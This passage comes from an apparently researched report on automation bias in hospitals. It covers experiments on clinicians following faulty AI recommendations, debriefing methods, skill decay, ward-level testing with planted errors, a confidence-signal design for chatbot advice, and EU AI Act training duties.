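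Without such a trial, hospitals have to judge how well the student results would apply to their staff. The main reason for caution is that the students' evidence was unusually clear. The students had learned exactly which readings to open, each reading was one click away, and the readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who checks a surprising recommendation may find an ambiguous scan or two conflicting notes. Failure exposure might make her look more carefully without helping her interpret what she finds.

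Clinicians may also have more room to improve than the Berlin students did. In the prescribing experiment, medical students opened the drug reference they needed in 15% of scenarios with wrong alerts, while the Berlin students with no earlier failure opened 92% of the readings they needed over two hours. If exposure to failures led clinicians to check a page they now usually ignore, its effect could be larger than in Berlin. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and there is no way to tell from them whether this advantage would outweigh the harder evidence.

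### A fair test in a hospital

A hospital could test whether seeing an AI system fail changes how staff check its output by comparing three groups. All would hear the same warning before working through simulated cases with the system. One group would see only correct output, another would encounter wrong recommendations, and the third would encounter missing alerts. Each group would work through the same number of cases, because clinicians might improve from simulator practice alone.

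Some weeks later, each person would work through new cases that included a wrong recommendation and a missing alert among mostly correct outputs. If the Berlin results apply to clinicians, those who had practised with either wrong recommendations or missing alerts would catch more of the kind they had practised with. If both groups also caught more of the other kind, the hospital could use a shorter course. The researchers should vary which failure comes first, because even the untrained group will become more alert after meeting one. The main measures should be how each person responds to the first failure of each kind and how often each group rejects correct output.

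A study of training needs its own untrained group, because the share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis without such training varies widely between experiments. Among students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 43% followed one in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment and 20% did in the next, although both used the same simulation. In the missed-alarm experiment, which used an earlier version, the figure was 74%. If a hospital trained its staff and 30% then accepted a planted error, the course would look like a success compared with 43% or 74% and a failure compared with 20%.

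A full three-group trial would need more staff than most hospitals can spare, so several would probably have to run it together. A single hospital that can train only half of a department this month could run a simpler trial by choosing that half at random and testing everyone before training the rest. This would give the hospital a fair comparison, and everyone would still be trained. The extra cost would be small, mainly for the additional test session.

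The test should also come much later than it did in the laboratory. In these experiments, the longest interval between one wrong diagnosis and the next was about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that people's reliance on automation at work develops over months and years. A nurse who sees a planted error in March may see thousands of correct outputs before the AI makes a serious mistake in November, and no result in the table covers a gap that long.

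| Who took part | Training or support | Outcome | Effect | When tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 engineering students, one later excluded (Bahner and colleagues) | Two missed alarms in practice, or a warning only | Overlooked the first new missed alarm | 18% with practice, 80% with a warning | Same day |
| The same students | The same | Followed a wrong diagnosis | 74% overall, no clear difference | Same day |
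| 88 engineering students (Reichenbach and colleagues) | One earlier wrong diagnosis, or a warning only | Followed a later wrong diagnosis | 5% after a failure, 20% without one | Half an hour to two hours later |
| 144 students (Skitka) | Briefing on automation bias, or told they could check | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 2.59 with the briefing, 3.84 without | Same session |
| The same students | Working in pairs or alone | Omission and commission errors | No clear difference | Same session |
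| 44 physicians | 20-hour AI course for everyone | Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% with sound suggestions, 73.3% with flawed ones; effect of the course unknown | After the course |
| Second-year medical students | Lecture on AI for everyone | Diagnoses before and after using a chatbot | Effect of the lecture unknown | After the lecture |

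## Debriefing, repeat practice and transfer to the ward

Clinicians learn little from AI errors they never discover. On a ward they often miss these errors, because one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the AI was right. Some patients recover despite the wrong treatment, and others get worse despite the right one.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a faulty AI after seeing many outcomes. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

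The labels were unrelated to recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the treatment was useless. Afterwards, the physicians rated how well the treatment worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
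| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective treatment: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective treatment: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless treatment: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless treatment: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who only counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was working. Physicians had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label to find the flaw, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

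That can't explain the second experiment, where patients with either label recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. The ratings still differed by about 20 points.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Doctors shouldn't normally abandon an established classification because of a few dozen patients. The high ratings for a useless treatment are harder to defend, since the physicians had watched untreated patients recover just as often. But no group worked without labels, so the AI may not have caused all of the overrating. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients get better anyway.

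Nobody told these physicians that the labels were wrong, while the Berlin students who learned to catch missed alarms were told how well they had done after each practice period. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, but together the results suggest that an instructor should point out the error rather than hope participants work it out.

### A debriefing, step by step

Suppose a doctor in a simulation accepts the AI's recommendation of enoxaparin twice a day for the woman who should get it once a day because her kidney function is very poor. In the debriefing suggested here, which draws on the experiments described so far, the instructor asks one question before revealing anything.

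Before the doctor learns that the dose was wrong, she takes about a minute to write down what she remembers of the kidney result and why she accepted the dose. Once she knows about the error, she may remember the evidence differently, and the instructor could no longer tell whether she had taken it in.

The instructor then tells the doctor that the recommendation was deliberately wrong and shows her the result that reveals the error. Leaving her to guess would use up time and could make her feel foolish.

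Next, they replay the log of what she opened and when. It might show that she opened the patient's weight after 40 seconds and the drug list after 70, then prescribed after 95 without opening the kidney result. They don't have to argue about how careful she was, and the log, together with her written answer, helps them identify how the error got through.

| What the log and written answer show | Likely explanation | What to practise |
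| --- | --- | --- |
| She never opened the kidney result | She checked too little | Opening it before every enoxaparin prescription |
| She opened it but can't say what it was | She looked without taking it in | Saying what she expects, then reading the actual result aloud |
| She opened it and remembers it correctly | She discounted it | Stopping when the record and the AI disagree, and calling the pharmacist |

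Some doctors in the last row will have understood the number without knowing that enoxaparin builds up when the kidneys fail. They need teaching about the drug before they practise checking AI.

The doctor and instructor then agree on one check that somebody else could see her do, such as opening the kidney result before she signs for enoxaparin. That is specific enough to look for in the next log, unlike "I'll be more careful."

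Finally, she works through new cases, most of them with correct AI output. In one, the AI gives a wrong dose of a different drug that the kidneys also clear. If the instructor used enoxaparin again, she could pass by remembering the last answer. A new drug shows whether she has learned to check kidney function for other drugs too.

### How well debriefing works

Research on debriefing in general is encouraging. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations. The average participant with a debriefing did better than about 75% of those without one. The 25% improvement they report is this rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, so a hospital shouldn't expect 25% fewer errors.

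The benefit was almost the same in medical samples (0.66). It fell to 0.54 when Tannenbaum and Cerasoli left out three studies with unusually large effects. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the apparent benefit may have other causes. Debriefings lasted only 18 minutes on average.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found a somewhat larger average benefit of 0.79. Debriefings worked better when participants reviewed an objective record of what they had done, which supports replaying the log. The earlier review found almost no benefit from video and similar aids, but only six of its samples clearly did not use them.

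The reviews also differ on who should lead the debriefing. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's review, debriefings with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one (0.75 and 0.25), although few studies included debriefings without a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that participants who led their own debriefing did particularly well if they had an objective record. A night team with no instructor available might learn a good deal from its own logs.

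The evidence for any particular debriefing method is weaker. *Debriefing Methods for Simulation in Healthcare* (2024) reviewed 70 studies and concluded that current debriefing techniques are not based on robust evidence. All three reviews cover training in general, so the size of the benefit for checking AI output is unknown.

### Shame, blame and blanket distrust

A debriefing about overreliance depends on honest answers. A doctor who thinks her manager will hear about the session may say she saw the kidney result and made a clinical judgement, when she never opened it. The instructor would then help her with the wrong problem. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli include a non-punitive purpose in their definition of a debriefing, and cite research on appraisals in which people who feared punishment became defensive and shared less.

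*Debriefing Methodologies in Nursing Simulation* warns that poor debriefing can make later simulations less effective and lead learners to repeat their errors. An instructor can reduce embarrassment by showing each person their own log privately and giving the group only totals. It may also help to mention that even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

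If the debriefing covers only the AI's mistake, participants may decide that it is safest to reject all of the AI's recommendations. The instructor should also replay a correct recommendation in the same detail, especially if someone refused it. For example, if a nurse ignored a correct sepsis alert and the simulated patient got antibiotics an hour late, the group should ask what she could have checked to confirm the alert, just as it asked what would have exposed the AI's mistake.

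### How quickly trained skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who did not use a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months and half the speed after about 13 months.

Studies differ widely on how well skill in medical procedures lasts after training. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, skill at an ultrasound examination of the heart through the esophagus fell by more than 30% in six months. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared doctors at different times after training in rare procedures on children. Performance was 15% lower after half a year, then stayed level for a few years, but by four years it was no better than without training. *Skill decline after CVC insertion simulation training* summarizes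 a review of critical procedures with more encouraging results. Average scores had dropped by three months in all four studies that tested then, but were still above the pre-training level after a year or more in all four that tested that late.

These figures are an uncertain guide to how long checking habits last. A doctor forgets a procedure because she rarely does it, whereas a nurse with sepsis software can practise checking on every shift. The danger is that the nurse gradually stops checking because she keeps finding the software right, even though she might still know exactly how to check when an instructor asks her to.

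There is no consensus on when to repeat simulation training, even for procedures, according to *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*. A short refresher after six months is a reasonable starting point. A hospital could improve on this guess by giving a random half of its staff a refresher at three months, then testing everyone at six months.

### Measuring transfer on the ward

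Simulation training tends to have a smaller effect on patients than on performance in the simulator. In *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education*, the average benefit over no training was 1.09 standard deviations for how well people carried out a skill, 0.81 for most measures of behaviour at work and 0.50 for effects on patients. These averages come from different sets of studies, so they don't compare the same courses in the simulator and on the ward. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, compared simulation training that required trainees to reach a set standard of competence with other simulation training. They found that requiring a standard had a large advantage in skills but a small one in behaviour at work and effects on patients, and few studies had measured the last two.

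The cheapest way to look for transfer is to check the electronic record's logs of who opened which page. A hospital could train half of a department and compare how often each half opens the kidney result before accepting a dose suggested by the AI. Nobody has to plant an error, so patients face no added risk. The logs won't show when a doctor asks a colleague for the result. Staff may also see the monitoring as surveillance and object, so the hospital should tell them beforehand, report only group figures and keep the data out of appraisals.

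Override rates, the share of AI outputs that staff reject, are more informative if the hospital calculates them separately for right and wrong outputs. If a tool is wrong 2 times in 100, somebody has to review about 2,500 outputs to find 50 errors, which takes 125 hours at three minutes each. Overnight head scans need no extra review, because a radiologist reads them in the morning anyway. Reviewers of other tools may find an error that is still affecting a patient, so they need a quick way to alert the treating team.

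An unannounced simulation on the ward tests behaviour under real working conditions. An actor might play a patient in an empty bed, with an error planted in the AI summary of the patient's invented record. Staff agree in advance that this may happen within the next three months. The invented record must stay separate from the real pharmacy and laboratory systems, and anyone on the ward must be able to stop the exercise if a real patient needs help. Organisers will rightly cancel the exercise on the busiest days, but the results will then make staff look more careful than they are during a surge.

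A hospital can also mix invented cases into live work. This suits radiology, where a test scan can be added to the reading queue with a false AI result, such as "no bleeding detected". If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and 1 in 500 is a test, she will see a test about once every two working weeks. The software reveals the test as soon as she signs her report, which gives her feedback that routine work rarely provides.

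A hospital that adds invented test cases to its radiologists' queue must never alter the AI output for a real patient. It must also make sure that nobody calls in a surgeon or takes other real action for an invented patient, and it must suspend the tests when urgent scans are waiting. Radiologists should know that the queue contains test cases. Knowing this may make them more watchful, which is good for patients but means the results won't show how they work when there are no tests.

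### Changing the tool instead

Training relies on staff remembering to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that instead changed what physicians saw, by adding a traffic-light signal to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Reviewers who didn't know which group each answer came from scored physicians with the signal 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it.

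According to the trial's registration, three language models each rated their confidence in a recommendation, and their average rating determined the signal. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical questions, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

Assuming equal group sizes, the trial's confidence interval implies a benefit of slightly under 0.6 standard deviations, close to the average for debriefing. The outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, but the signal produced this benefit without another training session. All the physicians had already completed at least 10 hours of training in using chatbots. Such training evidently leaves room for improvement, as the earlier trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also suggests.

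The signal may work less well in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, which may have made them easy for another model to detect. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, similar models may make the same one and rate the wrong answer highly, and one of the three models was GPT-5.1 itself. A green light on a wrong answer could then reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked it.

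Another change is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, as the Imperial doctors did with their doses. A doctor who has already written "probably a bleed" has a reason to pause when the software reports none. But the extra step takes time, and a busy doctor may enter anything to get past it. She may also stick to a wrong answer because she has already recorded it, even when the AI is right. This design makes most sense for infrequent, dangerous decisions, such as whether to operate.

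Changes to the tool reach temporary staff on their first shift and don't depend on anyone's memory. But a signal such as a red light can only prompt a doctor to look. She still has to know which page to open and what the result means, so a hospital that adds a signal should use the same one in its simulations.

### Why staff need practice without AI

A clinician can check an AI's reading of a scan only if she can read the scan herself. Sánchez's review found only one study with direct evidence on whether regular use of AI weakens such skills. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their hospitals introduced software that marks possible growths, and in 22.4% in the three months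 after.

If the software caused the whole drop, doctors working without it would have detected adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. But Sánchez points out that the study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* likewise advises caution. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. If the effect is real, they may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively.

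Some evidence also suggests that learning with AI helps. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without the software, and reported that those trained with it later performed better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the result could reflect who happened to be in each group. The finding is compatible with the Polish study, because beginners might learn from the software's marks while experienced doctors come to rely on them.

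The evidence is too limited to say how much unaided practice doctors need, but the possible harm justifies some. A department could switch the software off for one randomly chosen session a fortnight and compare detection rates over time, as long as a second doctor or a later AI review checks for missed findings. Simulation is safer still because doctors read old scans without AI, and it also lets them see the correct answers immediately.

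### Staff time and legal duties

The main burden of this training is time away from patients. Suppose a ward trains 40 people in groups of four, using screen-based cases. A 75-minute session allows for an 8-minute briefing, six 7-minute cases, an 18-minute debriefing and one new case. Training all 40 people takes 50 hours of staff time and 12.5 hours of the instructor's. A 25-minute refresher six months later brings the combined first-year total to about 83 hours, excluding time spent writing the cases.

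Suppose the same staff meet 200 convincing AI errors a year. If training stopped 15 in every 100 from getting through, the difference found in the larger Berlin experiment, it would prevent 30 mistakes, with less than three hours of training for each. If the benefit were a third as large, each prevented mistake would take about eight hours. Checking may take more time than the training. One extra minute per shift adds up to 133 hours a year for 40 people working 200 shifts each. A hospital that trains staff to check more but gives them no time to do it should expect the habit to fade.

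Some hospitals will also have a legal reason to provide training. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also names automation bias as something they should be aware of. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

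The Act does not require simulation or set a number of training hours, so a hospital could try to satisfy it with a slideshow and an attendance list. Verification scores and responses to planted errors, measured before and after training, would be much better evidence that staff can oversee the AI.
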